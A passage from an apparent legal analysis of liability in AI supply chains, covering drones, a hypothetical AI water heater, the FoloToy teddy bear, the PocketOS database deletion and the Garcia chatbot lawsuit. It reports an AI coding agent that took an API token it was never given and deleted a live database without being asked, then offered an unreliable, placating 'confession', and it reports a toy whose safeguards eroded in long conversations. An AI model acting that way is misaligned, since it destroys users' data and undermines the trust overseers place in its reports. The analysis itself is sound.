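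Ramirez imagines a delivery drone that receives a false GPS signal, leaves its route and hits a pedestrian. The traffic service does not notice in time, and the drone's software does not trigger an emergency landing. The pedestrian might have claims against the operator, the remote pilot, the manufacturer, the traffic service, the company that supplies shared airspace data and the state. Each of them may hold different records, and U-space has no equivalent of an airliner's flight recorder.

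No specific EU rule covers the traffic service's liability. Scott and Hartmann (2024), in *International aviation law on liability*, note that the EU has neither special liability rules for drones nor a common negligence law, so the service's liability depends on national law. In Germany, the pedestrian could still claim from the keeper. The lack of a specific EU rule there mainly affects keepers trying to recover what they paid and victims whose losses exceed the liability limit.

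The new product rules may fill part of this gap. The European Parliament and Council give live traffic data in a navigation system as an example of a related service. A drone's traffic service would probably be a component if the manufacturer sold it with the drone, but it would probably be outside the manufacturer's control if the operator subscribed to it separately. The pedestrian could argue that the traffic company's software was itself a product, but the company would answer that it had sold a service, and the Directive does not cover services as such.

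### A product built on another company's AI model

The same issue arises when a company connects its product to someone else's AI model. Suppose a company sells a water heater that sends spoken instructions to a model run by another company, and the model replies with a command. A resident asks for a slightly warmer shower, the model sets the heater to 70 degrees Celsius, and the water scalds her.

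A rule like section 76 would not help the resident, because she owns the heater. If it had scalded a guest, the rule would have made her pay. Owner liability works well for drones because they usually injure strangers, but AI products often harm the people who use them.

Under the Directive, the heater company is the manufacturer. It is liable for a defective heater even if the model caused the defect, because it chose to connect the model to the heater. The resident can therefore claim against a company she knows, without first finding out whether the heater or the model failed.

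The model provider probably counts as a component maker. The heater can't respond to speech without the model, and the recitals list a voice assistant that controls products as a related service. But the recitals name providers of AI *systems* as manufacturers and do not mention providers of general-purpose models. A model provider might argue that it sells a general tool, not a heater part. That argument seems weak, since many physical components are general-purpose too, but no court has decided the question.

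The answer could change if the resident had linked the heater to her own account with a model provider. If the heater company had only made this possible, the model would not be a component within its control. She might then have to argue that the model was a separate defective product.

Even if the model is a component, its provider is liable only if the model itself was defective. It is hard to say how reliable a general-purpose model must be. If it misreads one instruction in a million, and 100,000 heaters each send it ten instructions a day, it will make about one mistake a day. A court might accept that error rate for a general-purpose model and still find the heater defective because it had no fixed maximum temperature.

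The model provider would then have a good defence, because the danger came from the heater's design. It might also point to the heater company's system prompt, because the defence covers instructions that a manufacturer gives to a component maker, such as a specification for a custom part. But it is unsettled whether a prompt that software sends automatically counts as such an instruction, especially if nobody at the model provider read it. The defence would be weaker if the provider had advertised its model as safe for controlling household equipment without further checks.

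Suppose the heater worked safely for a year and the mistakes began after the provider updated the model. The provider could not easily avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after sale, since it controlled the update. The heater company probably could not use that defence either if it had agreed to automatic updates. If the provider changed the model without telling the heater company, the company might say it had not agreed to that change. A court would have to decide whether agreeing to use a hosted model includes agreeing to later versions.

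If the heater went on sale in November 2026, before the new rules' start date, and the model changed in 2027, the old rules might still apply. The resident could argue that a large enough update had created a new product, but would need to show that the update had substantially changed the heater's performance or purpose and made it more dangerous.

The heater company may also have trained the model further on its own data. If it downloaded the model and changed it substantially, it could become the manufacturer of the modified model. If it used the model provider's training service, the provider arguably consented to the change and may remain responsible as well. A developer that released its model for free might be exempt, but only if it did so outside a commercial activity, which could be hard to show for a company that gives away one model to attract customers for another.

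Some AI products only give advice. If an app told the resident that 70 degrees was a safe temperature and she set the heater herself, the app company could argue that she had relied on information, which is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a printed newspaper was not a defective product merely because it contained wrong health advice. An AI app is different because its software produces the advice for each user, and a fault in that software may be why the advice is wrong. How far the ruling applies to AI is still unsettled.

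To find out what happened, the resident would want the heater company's record of the command and the model provider's record of which version produced it. If she sued both companies, she could ask the court to order each to disclose its records. A 70-degree shower is probably an obvious malfunction, so the court could presume that the heater was defective. It is less clear that the court could presume a defect in the model, because the missing temperature limit could have caused the same malfunction.

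If both companies are liable, the resident can collect full compensation from either one. If the heater company pays, it may struggle to recover money from the model provider, whose contract may limit what it owes business customers. The European Parliament and Council expressly addressed one such arrangement, in which a manufacturer agrees not to claim against a small software supplier. Here the software supplier may be much larger than the heater company. National law will decide whether the supplier's contract can leave the heater company to bear the loss.

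## A talking toy built on another company's model, 2025

Toymakers already sell products that work like the hypothetical water heater. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, reported that a talking teddy bear called Kumma had discussed sex in explicit detail with the group's testers. FoloToy, a company based in Singapore, sold the bear, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o model unless the owner chose another. The next day OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models. The suspension could mean FoloToy was at fault, or that OpenAI had enough control over the toy to share the responsibility.

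### What the testers heard

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys and tested the three that worked. They asked the toys about dangerous household objects and mature topics at the start of a conversation, and again during conversations of 10 minutes to an hour. The testers were adults. The toys did not always give the same answer to the same question, so the published replies are only a sample.

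In short conversations, Kumma tended to give some information about a sensitive subject and then suggest talking about something else. It also told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult.

The bear's safeguards were much weaker in long conversations. When a tester raised one sexual topic, the bear explained it in increasing detail and introduced others that the tester had not mentioned. Murray and colleagues accept that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. Their tests are good evidence of what the bear could say to a child, but not of how often a child would hear it.

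All these replies came from GPT-4o, but the bear's most widely quoted answer, step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, came from Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. The testers had used FoloToy's website to switch the bear to that model. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public database of AI incidents, wrongly attributes the match instructions to GPT-4o. *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, by Futurism reporter Landymore, makes the opposite mistake and attributes the advice about finding knives and pills to Mistral.

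These mistakes could matter in court. If a child had followed the match instructions and burned a hand, OpenAI's model would have had nothing to do with the injury. The parents could not have learned this from the bear, because it was the same Kumma whichever model was answering.

### Who controlled the bear, and who had the records

| Party | What it controlled | Records it probably had | What the testers could see |
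|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, its usage policies, and FoloToy's access | Account details, recent requests and replies, and any alerts from its automatic checks | Published policies |
| FoloToy | Default model, system prompt, filters, age claim and sale | System prompt, filter settings, and a log of which model answered | Product page, settings website and the bear's replies |
| Parents | When and where the child used the bear, and a few settings | The settings they chose, and their memory of what they overheard | The same settings, because the testers had bought the bear as ordinary customers |

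Mistral would have had the records for conversations that used its model.

The testers could not tell what had caused the bear's bad replies. FoloToy might have given GPT-4o no instructions about children, or careful instructions that the model stopped following after half an hour, and the bear would have sounded much the same either way. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, has published an open letter asking AI toy companies to disclose their product design, data practices and safety testing. Those disclosures would help outsiders tell these cases apart.

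Parents had little practical control. FoloToy advertised a dashboard for monitoring a child's experience, but Murray and colleagues found that it gave no information about how the child was using the toy. A parent who wanted to know would have had to sit beside the child and listen, possibly for an hour. Another toymaker, Curio, gave parents full transcripts of its toy's conversations, so FoloToy could probably have done the same. A parent who switched the bear to Mistral made a choice that affected its replies, but FoloToy had offered that option.

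FoloToy also stated no age range for the bear. The omission would probably not help the company much, since a teddy bear is plainly a children's product.

The other toys suggest that a product company can do a lot to prevent such failures. Curio's toy kept to its limits even in long conversations, and it may run on an OpenAI model, since Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data. Another toy, Miko 3, remembered almost nothing from one question to the next, so a conversation could not drift towards sex. But Murray and colleagues could not establish which models these toys used, so a better model may explain some of the difference. Other companies also had weak safeguards. Common Sense Media (2026), a children's media charity, tested three other AI toys and judged 27 percent of their replies unsuitable for children.

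In August 2025, OpenAI said publicly that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Its knowledge of this weakness counts against it, because it was selling access to the model. The warning also counts against FoloToy, which could have read it and limited how long the bear would talk.

### Suspension, audit and return to sale

OpenAI told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* that FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its products and began a company-wide safety audit.

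The bear was back on sale before the end of the month. FoloToy said it had spent a full week on review and testing, strengthened its content moderation, and added new safety rules through its cloud system. Landymore reports in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught Telling Kids* that PIRG researcher RJ Cross thought a week was rather short but said the real question was whether the toys performed better.

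PIRG reported in December that Kumma no longer gave its worst answers, which had explained how to light matches and discussed sexual kinks (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). But the retest could not show whether the improvement came from FoloToy's new rules or from a different model.

It is unclear which model the bear was using. In late November, FoloToy's settings website offered two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. But eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In March 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, while FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. Landymore suggests in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy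 may have been making a false claim, using a new account under another name, or running one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. FoloToy could also have bought access through a reseller.

American politicians have treated AI toys as an industry-wide problem. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and six other companies, none of them toymakers, to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. In March 2026 two senators asked the FTC to investigate whether Mattel and other toy companies were marketing AI toys deceptively (Office of Senator Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children from Risky, Age-Inappropriate AI*, 2026). The FTC's 2025 orders can compel a company to hand over information that PIRG had no power to demand, but they do not decide whether anyone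 broke the law.

### Cutting off a customer and recalling a drone

A drone manufacturer usually cannot take back an aircraft it has sold. It can announce a recall or release a software update, but the owner can ignore the recall and keep the drone offline.

A company that hosts an AI model has more power after the sale, because the product needs the model for every reply. OpenAI could stop GPT-4o from answering through every Kumma that relied on FoloToy's account, including the bears already sold, which FoloToy's halt to sales did not affect.

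But OpenAI could not stop the bears from talking, since FoloToy could connect them to another company's model. FoloToy had broader control, because it could change the safety rules for all its bears or turn off the service.

The power to suspend customers is also of little use to a provider that does not know who they are. Harding describes a toy rabbit that its Chinese maker, Alilo, advertised as using GPT-4o mini. OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no requests from Alilo's domain. Either the advertisement was wrong or the requests were reaching OpenAI by a route it had not recognised. A drone manufacturer has a similar problem when a buyer resells the aircraft, although an investigator can at least find a serial number in the wreckage.

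PIRG's follow-up report in March 2026 suggests that providers could learn more about developers' plans at sign-up. Its researchers signed up for developer access, which lets a company's software send requests to a model. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked them no substantive questions about their plans, while Anthropic asked whether their product was for minors. The researchers then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so Anthropic's question did not stop them from building the toy on its platform.

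### What a usage policy settles

OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it does allow other companies to build children's products on its models. Its usage policies require those companies to keep minors safe and not expose them to sexual or violent content. OpenAI also told Harding that companies that make children's products must get parental consent where the law requires it. Murray and colleagues could start using Kumma without giving that consent, so FoloToy may have broken the requirement regardless of what the bear said.

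These policies are useful evidence against FoloToy because they show that OpenAI had told the company what to prevent. They also gave OpenAI grounds to suspend it. But a child who plays with the bear has not agreed to them, and OpenAI cannot remove its own legal duties to that child by making FoloToy responsible for child safety. A court may still find it reasonable for OpenAI to rely on a customer that has accepted that responsibility.

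How reasonable that is depends partly on whether the provider checks. Google's rule is stricter than OpenAI's and prohibits developers from using its models in services aimed at under-18s. PIRG still found five toys whose makers claimed to use Google's models. Some toymakers' claims were doubtful (a few misspelled the names of OpenAI's products), but a provider is better placed than a parent to find out which are true.

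### Does the suspension show fault or control?

OpenAI said it suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, which supports the view that FoloToy was at fault. But OpenAI had an interest in blaming its customer, and it acted a day after an embarrassing report. The bear performed worse than the other toys and lacked monitoring for parents, and these facts are better evidence against FoloToy than the suspension.

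The case for sharing responsibility starts with how quickly OpenAI acted. OpenAI also told Fox Business (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*) that it monitors and enforces its rules to prevent its services from harming minors. If OpenAI could detect a dangerous toy and cut it off, a claimant could ask why it waited for a consumer group to find this one.

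This argument goes too far if it relies only on the power to suspend. A landlord can evict a tenant without being responsible for everything the tenant does. Under American component-maker rules, a claimant would still have to show that GPT-4o was defective or that OpenAI played a substantial role in fitting it into the bear. If courts treated every suspension as an admission of responsibility, providers would have a reason to leave dangerous customers connected, much as Cooper feared that liability would discourage geofences.

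American courts would probably treat the suspension much like the wind alert that Damoda added after the Melbourne crash. Suppose GPT-4o had told a child where to find pills, and the child had swallowed some before the suspension. The family generally could not use the suspension to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they could use it to prove that OpenAI had control, if OpenAI denied that. They would need other evidence of what OpenAI should have done with that control. Courts have begun to consider claims against companies further up the supply chain from a chatbot, but a case involving a suspended toymaker would raise its own questions of fact.

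The most important question is probably what OpenAI knew before 13 November, when PIRG published its report. FoloToy's product page advertised GPT-4o, and OpenAI would have received the bear's system prompt with each request. If that prompt described a teddy bear talking to a child, OpenAI had the information on its servers, even if no employee had read it. The case for shared responsibility would be much stronger if OpenAI's automatic checks had flagged sexual conversations from FoloToy's account and nobody had acted. If the checks had flagged nothing, a court would need to know whether they had missed such conversations or there had been none.

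The system prompt and filters would also show how much care FoloToy had taken. An expert could replay one of the hour-long conversations with the original prompt, and again with clear instructions about children. Suppose GPT-4o gave explicit replies in 60 of 100 runs with FoloToy's prompt, but in only 5 of 100 with the clearer one. That would point strongly to FoloToy. If the clearer instructions made almost no difference, a weakness in the model would be the more likely cause, though FoloToy would still have to explain why it let a children's toy talk for an hour without a reset. The expert would need the prompt from FoloToy and the same version of GPT-4o from OpenAI.

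## A coding agent deletes a company's database

On Friday 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding product made by Anysphere, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The data was on servers run by Railway, a cloud host.

Unlike FoloToy's bear, which could only talk, a coding agent can also send commands that other companies' computers carry out. This case therefore involves one more party, a hosting company that received a harmful command and could have delayed or refused it.

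### The founder's account and Railway's

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the fullest account the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate version of the system where developers try out changes. Some login details did not match, and the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway.

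To do that, it needed an API token, a kind of password that lets one program give instructions to another. It found one in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send Railway a single command, which deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the live customer data.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a valid token on the user's machine and that Railway deleted the volume immediately. But he and Crane describe the token differently. Crane, who had created it to add and remove web domains, says that nothing warned him it could also delete data, and that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says that this token covered the whole account, but that tokens limited to one workspace or one project also existed.

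Both may be partly right. Crane mainly wanted to limit what a program could do, while the narrower tokens limit where it can act. Still, a token restricted to staging might have saved the database. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest other copy he could find was three months old. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. By 27 April it had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

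Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he had connected with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). But Crane had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving at rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. If Railway could have restored the data in half an hour on Friday, its slow response caused much of Saturday's disruption, whoever was responsible for the deletion.

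Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. ABC News asked both for comment.

### Who could have prevented the loss at each step

| Step | Who could have prevented it, and how | Record | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane creates a token with access to the whole account | PocketOS, by choosing a narrower one; Railway, by making its powers clear | Token's scope and creation date | Railway |
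| The token stays in a file the agent can read | PocketOS, by storing it elsewhere | The file and its history | PocketOS |
| Someone gives the agent a task in staging | PocketOS, by keeping live credentials off that machine | Prompt, project rules and approval setting | PocketOS and Anysphere |
| The agent finds the token and writes the deletion command | Anthropic, by training the model to stop and ask; Anysphere, by limiting which files it can read | Model output and tool calls | PocketOS and Anysphere; Anthropic for a time |
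| Cursor runs the command | Anysphere, by requiring approval; PocketOS, by not waiving it | Approval record and terminal history | PocketOS and Anysphere |
| Railway deletes the volume | Railway, by delaying the deletion | Log of the request | Railway |
| The recent backups appear lost | Railway, by keeping them visible; PocketOS, by keeping its own copy elsewhere | Backup records | Railway and PocketOS |

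Any one of several precautions would probably have prevented the harm, so the table alone doesn't show how to divide the blame. A court would also ask what each party knew and how burdensome each precaution would have been.

Railway does badly on both points. Its dashboard already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours. In an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab described that delay and wrote that accidental deletions are the fault of the tools, not "a skill issue". But the older route that the agent used had no delay until Railway added one within days of the incident. Railway has a good argument against requiring confirmation through a pop-up, because automated scripts need commands to work without a person present. That argument does not apply to a delay, which does not require anyone to be there.

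The command also specified a volume but not an environment. Railway's code for delayed deletions, as shown in the earlier post, uses both to look up a volume. If the older route had required both, the agent would have had to specify either staging or the live system.

Anysphere's responsibility depends on a setting that Crane does not mention. Cursor can require the user to approve each terminal command, or it can run commands automatically. If a PocketOS employee saw this command and approved it, PocketOS takes on much of the blame. If PocketOS had turned on automatic running, Anysphere's share of the blame depends on how clearly it had explained the risk. If approval was required and Cursor ran the command anyway, Cursor's safeguard failed.

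Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that might destroy live systems. Cursor's protections were less complete than this suggests. According to a support reply in *Critical incident*, a Cursor forum thread about a different deletion, Cursor's protection for files outside a project covers editing tools but not terminal commands, and the PocketOS agent used a terminal command.

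Anthropic had evidence that the model could behave like this. In its system card for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" but did not consider it serious enough to affect the release. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a more specific warning about "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal use. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*, Anthropic had documented the model taking risky actions without permission before releasing Opus 4.6 on 5 February, eleven weeks before the deletion.

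These warnings count against Anthropic, which sold the model anyway, but also against Anysphere, which could have read them and made Cursor ask before using any password the user had not supplied. A better model would also have helped. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic system card, reports a test in which Opus 4.6 had destructive-action rates of 40 to 48 percent and its successor, Mythos Preview, had rates of 18 to 25 percent. The testers had written part of the model's side of the exchange, so these figures do not measure how often either model destroys things in ordinary use. But they suggest that nobody should rely on the model as the only safeguard.

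PocketOS could also have taken easy precautions. Information Age reports that when critics said Crane had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". That is a weak defence of leaving a token where the agent could read it, though a better one if he had no reason to know what the token could do.

The records needed to settle most of this probably exist. In May 2026 another Cursor user lost about 250 gigabytes from a live server after typing only "sync". In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, the user describes recovering the conversation, the exact tool calls and timestamps to the millisecond from the damaged machine. Support asked for the conversation's request ID, the exact command and the setting that controls whether commands run automatically. Crane published the command, but not his prompt or that setting.

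PocketOS could alter the logs on its own machine, so Railway's log of the request would be a useful check on them, much as radar was for the New York drone pilot's tablet. Railway's log would show when the command arrived and which token came with it, but might not show whether a person or an agent had sent it.

### The agent's written "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this reply as a confession.

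The agent's explanation is much weaker evidence than a flight log. Even a damaged or inaccurate log contains measurements made during the flight, whereas the agent produced its explanation afterwards. When asked for its reasons, a language model responds by continuing the conversation, which by then included the command, its result and the demand for an explanation. It has no stored record of its motives, and it could produce the same apology whether or not it described what had led to the command.

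An investigator can check parts of the statement. The prompt would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion, and the tool calls would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. But the agent's claim that it "guessed" is hard to verify unless it wrote something similar before sending the command. Even then, its written reasoning may leave out part of what influenced the model.

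The statement, as Crane published it, also doesn't mention the token, which was arguably the clearest sign that the agent had gone beyond its task. The rule it quotes prohibits destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. Crane reads the statement as proof that the agent ignored its safety rules, but the quoted rule may have been too narrow, which would be the fault of whoever wrote it.

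Other agents have apologised similarly. One from the coding company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 and called it a "catastrophic failure on my part", according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025). Another deleted a law professor's lecture notes and wrote "You're right to be angry", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* attributes the PocketOS apology to the same eagerness to please found in consumer chatbots. An agent that accepts all the blame may be responding to the user's mood, and its apology is not evidence of whether Railway should have delayed the deletion.

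An investigator could test such an explanation by giving the same model the same conversation 20 times and asking for its reasons each time. If the model gave five different reasons, the investigator would have little basis for believing the one Crane happened to receive.

### Using the log to divide responsibility

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a way for courts to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design, based on the full log of prompts, tool calls and approvals. The paper does not discuss PocketOS but works through similar cases, including one in which an agent that was supposed to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs.

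The scheme asks four questions about the particular step that caused the harm.

| Yao's question | Answer for the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|
| Had a person set an overall goal? | Yes, a routine task in staging, though Crane has not published the prompt |
| Do stated sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? | Probably, if the log shows the agent trying to fix the login problem so that it could finish the task |
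| Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions? | The token allowed it technically, but Crane had created the token for something else |
| Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? | It was high-risk, because it destroyed live data and affected the rental companies; the approval record would show whether anyone confirmed it |

If the log connects the goal to the deletion, Yao would compare the agent to an independent contractor, because the agent chose how to pursue the goal PocketOS set. A client is not usually liable for a contractor's methods, so more of the responsibility would fall on the companies that let the agent take such a step without adequate limits. PocketOS could still be partly at fault if it had knowingly turned off approvals.

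If the log shows no connection, Yao would compare the agent to an employee who has abandoned the job to do something else. The developer would then be strictly liable for a defective design. But the login problem arose during the task, so the contractor comparison fits better, even though Abdelwahab describes the agent as deleting the data to fix "something unrelated".

A weakness of the comparison is that an injured person can sue a human contractor but not an AI agent, so somebody else has to be the defendant. Yao chooses the developer or the company that deployed the agent. That is reasonable, since those companies can add approval steps, but it is a policy choice that does not follow from the law on contractors.

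The four questions also do not distinguish between Anysphere and Anthropic. Anysphere controlled the approvals and Anthropic trained the model, so a court would need to examine each failure separately.

Railway is the hardest party to fit into Yao's scheme. Yao says that a "tool provider" may be liable in the Davos case, but the scheme mainly examines the exchange between the person and the agent. Railway had no part in that exchange, and the agent reached it with a token nobody had meant the agent to use. Yet Railway could probably have prevented the loss most easily. A court using Yao's scheme would also need to ask whether the system that received the command should have delayed or refused it.

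Yao's proposal on missing records is more useful here. Courts could treat inadequate logs as evidence of a defective design and shift the burden of proof to the company that controlled the logging. That would give Anysphere a reason to keep reliable records of approvals. PocketOS should not benefit from this rule if it had the records and deleted them.

### Two simpler answers

Many people online blamed Crane alone. The title of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), comes from that reaction. Someone replying in the Cursor forum thread *Permission & Security Concern!* similarly argued that if users permit an action in their settings, it happens with their consent "even if AI makes mistakes".

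It makes sense to hold PocketOS, as the agent's user, responsible to the rental companies. They chose and paid PocketOS, and had no say over Cursor or Railway. PocketOS could compensate them first and then try to recover the money from its suppliers, much as a British drone owner can after paying an injured passer-by.

It is less fair as a final way to divide the loss. General permission to run commands does not include permission to delete a live database, and PocketOS could not have added a delay to Railway's system. If users always bore the whole loss, Railway would have had less reason to add one.

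The other simple answer is that the company that built the agent should pay. This is easier to apply when one company supplies both the product and the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. In the PocketOS case, however, Anysphere built the product and Anthropic trained the model. Making either company pay for everything would also overlook Railway's missing delay and PocketOS's exposed token.

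Yao's approach is better than the other two because it can account for both the user's choices and the product's design. When the host is included, the published facts point most strongly to Railway and suggest a smaller share for PocketOS. Anysphere's share could be large or small, depending on the approval setting. Anthropic's depends partly on what it had told Anysphere about the model's tendency to collect tokens.

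The contracts may matter more than any of this. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers, but PocketOS lost business and working time, with no injury or physical damage. American courts often leave purely financial losses between businesses to their contracts, and software contracts commonly cap what the supplier owes. If Railway's cap was a few months' fees, PocketOS might recover very little even after proving that Railway was mostly to blame.

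## A chatbot lawsuit against two companies, and how mock jurors divide blame

PocketOS's contracts may decide who pays for its lost business, but a contract between two companies does not bind an outsider harmed by their product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued both the company that ran a chatbot app and Google, which had allegedly supplied the technology behind it. The companies agreed to settle before trial, so no court decided who was at fault.

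Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024. For about ten months he had used Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that the app was dangerous for children and that nobody had warned her about it.

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), dismissed Garcia's claim that the companies had intentionally caused her emotional distress and let her other claims proceed. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would support a plausible claim. The order therefore shows what Garcia would have had to prove, but contains no findings about what either company did.

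### When a chatbot app counts as a product

In Florida, strict liability applies only to products. The companies argued that the app was a service and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim.

American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and expressions as products. A parent cannot bring a product liability claim on the ground that a video game's story inspired a crime. But courts may treat the app or device that delivers the content as a product. The judge cited a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver. That claim was about how the app worked, not any message it contained.

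Some of Garcia's complaints were about content, such as sexual conversations. Others were about design: the app did not confirm users' ages, gave users no way to report problems, did not let them exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms. The judge treated the app as a product only for the design complaints.

That distinction works well for age checks, which have nothing to do with what a chatbot says, but less well for human mannerisms such as nervous stutters and sounds like "uhm", which consist largely of words. If the same approach applied to FoloToy's bear, a parent would have a stronger claim over the lack of a time limit on conversations than over any particular reply.

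At that stage, the judge was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech, so the companies could raise the argument again later with evidence about how the system produced its replies.

### Google as alleged component maker and alleged helper

Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on the language model LaMDA. According to Garcia, Google refused to release LaMDA publicly in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left to start their own company. In May 2023 Google began supplying that company with cloud computing and specialised chips. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to the startup's model and brought the founders back to Google.

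Garcia's first theory was that Google had made a component of the app. Under Florida's component-maker rules, she had to show either that the component was defective or that Google had played a substantial role in fitting it into the app.

The judge explained that Google would not be a component maker if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app's underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google". To support the claim that Google helped fit the model into the app, she alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. The judge found these allegations enough for the claim against Google to proceed.

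The argument about cloud services is the weaker part of this theory, because a supplier can be essential without having any say in how its customer designs a product. The judge cited a case in which a company had designed car seats with a carmaker, and that alone did not count as a substantial role in fitting the seats into the car. At trial, Garcia would have needed evidence that Google's staff had helped build the model into the app.

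She also argued that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. As in the Ubiquiti case, she had to show actual knowledge and substantial help, not just carelessness. The judge found both plausible because Google's own researchers had studied the dangers of its models and Google had adapted its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs. The judge contrasted this case with *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided the Islamic State by letting it use the platform on the same terms as everyone else.

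The evidence of knowledge could easily have looked different at trial. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge could not yet consider what either company had done about the risks after 2021. Knowing that an early model was risky is also different from knowing that another company's later app was defective. Google also denied the component theory. It told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any part of it.

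Garcia could describe her son's conversations, but the two companies held most of the evidence about the model's history. So she could only allege on "information and belief", meaning without direct proof, that the model had started at Google.

In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle the lawsuit, so no jury heard evidence about where the model came from. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The companies also agreed to settle similar lawsuits in Colorado, New York and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreement as "in principle".

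*Garcia* is an imperfect guide to cases like FoloToy's, because Character Technologies trained the model behind its own app and Google was further upstream. A claimant could more easily describe OpenAI as a component maker, since FoloToy's bear sent a child's words directly to OpenAI's model. But aiding and abetting would be harder to prove against OpenAI if FoloToy had the same access, on the same terms, as thousands of other developers, because OpenAI's position would then be closer to Twitter's.

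### How often mock jurors blame the AI itself

If *Garcia* had gone to trial, the jury could have assigned fault to the two companies but not to the chatbot, because an AI system is not a legal person. Some jurors might still have wanted to blame the chatbot. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) let mock jurors blame an AI system in four invented cases, each involving a loss of $100,000.

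| Case | What happened | Answers that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
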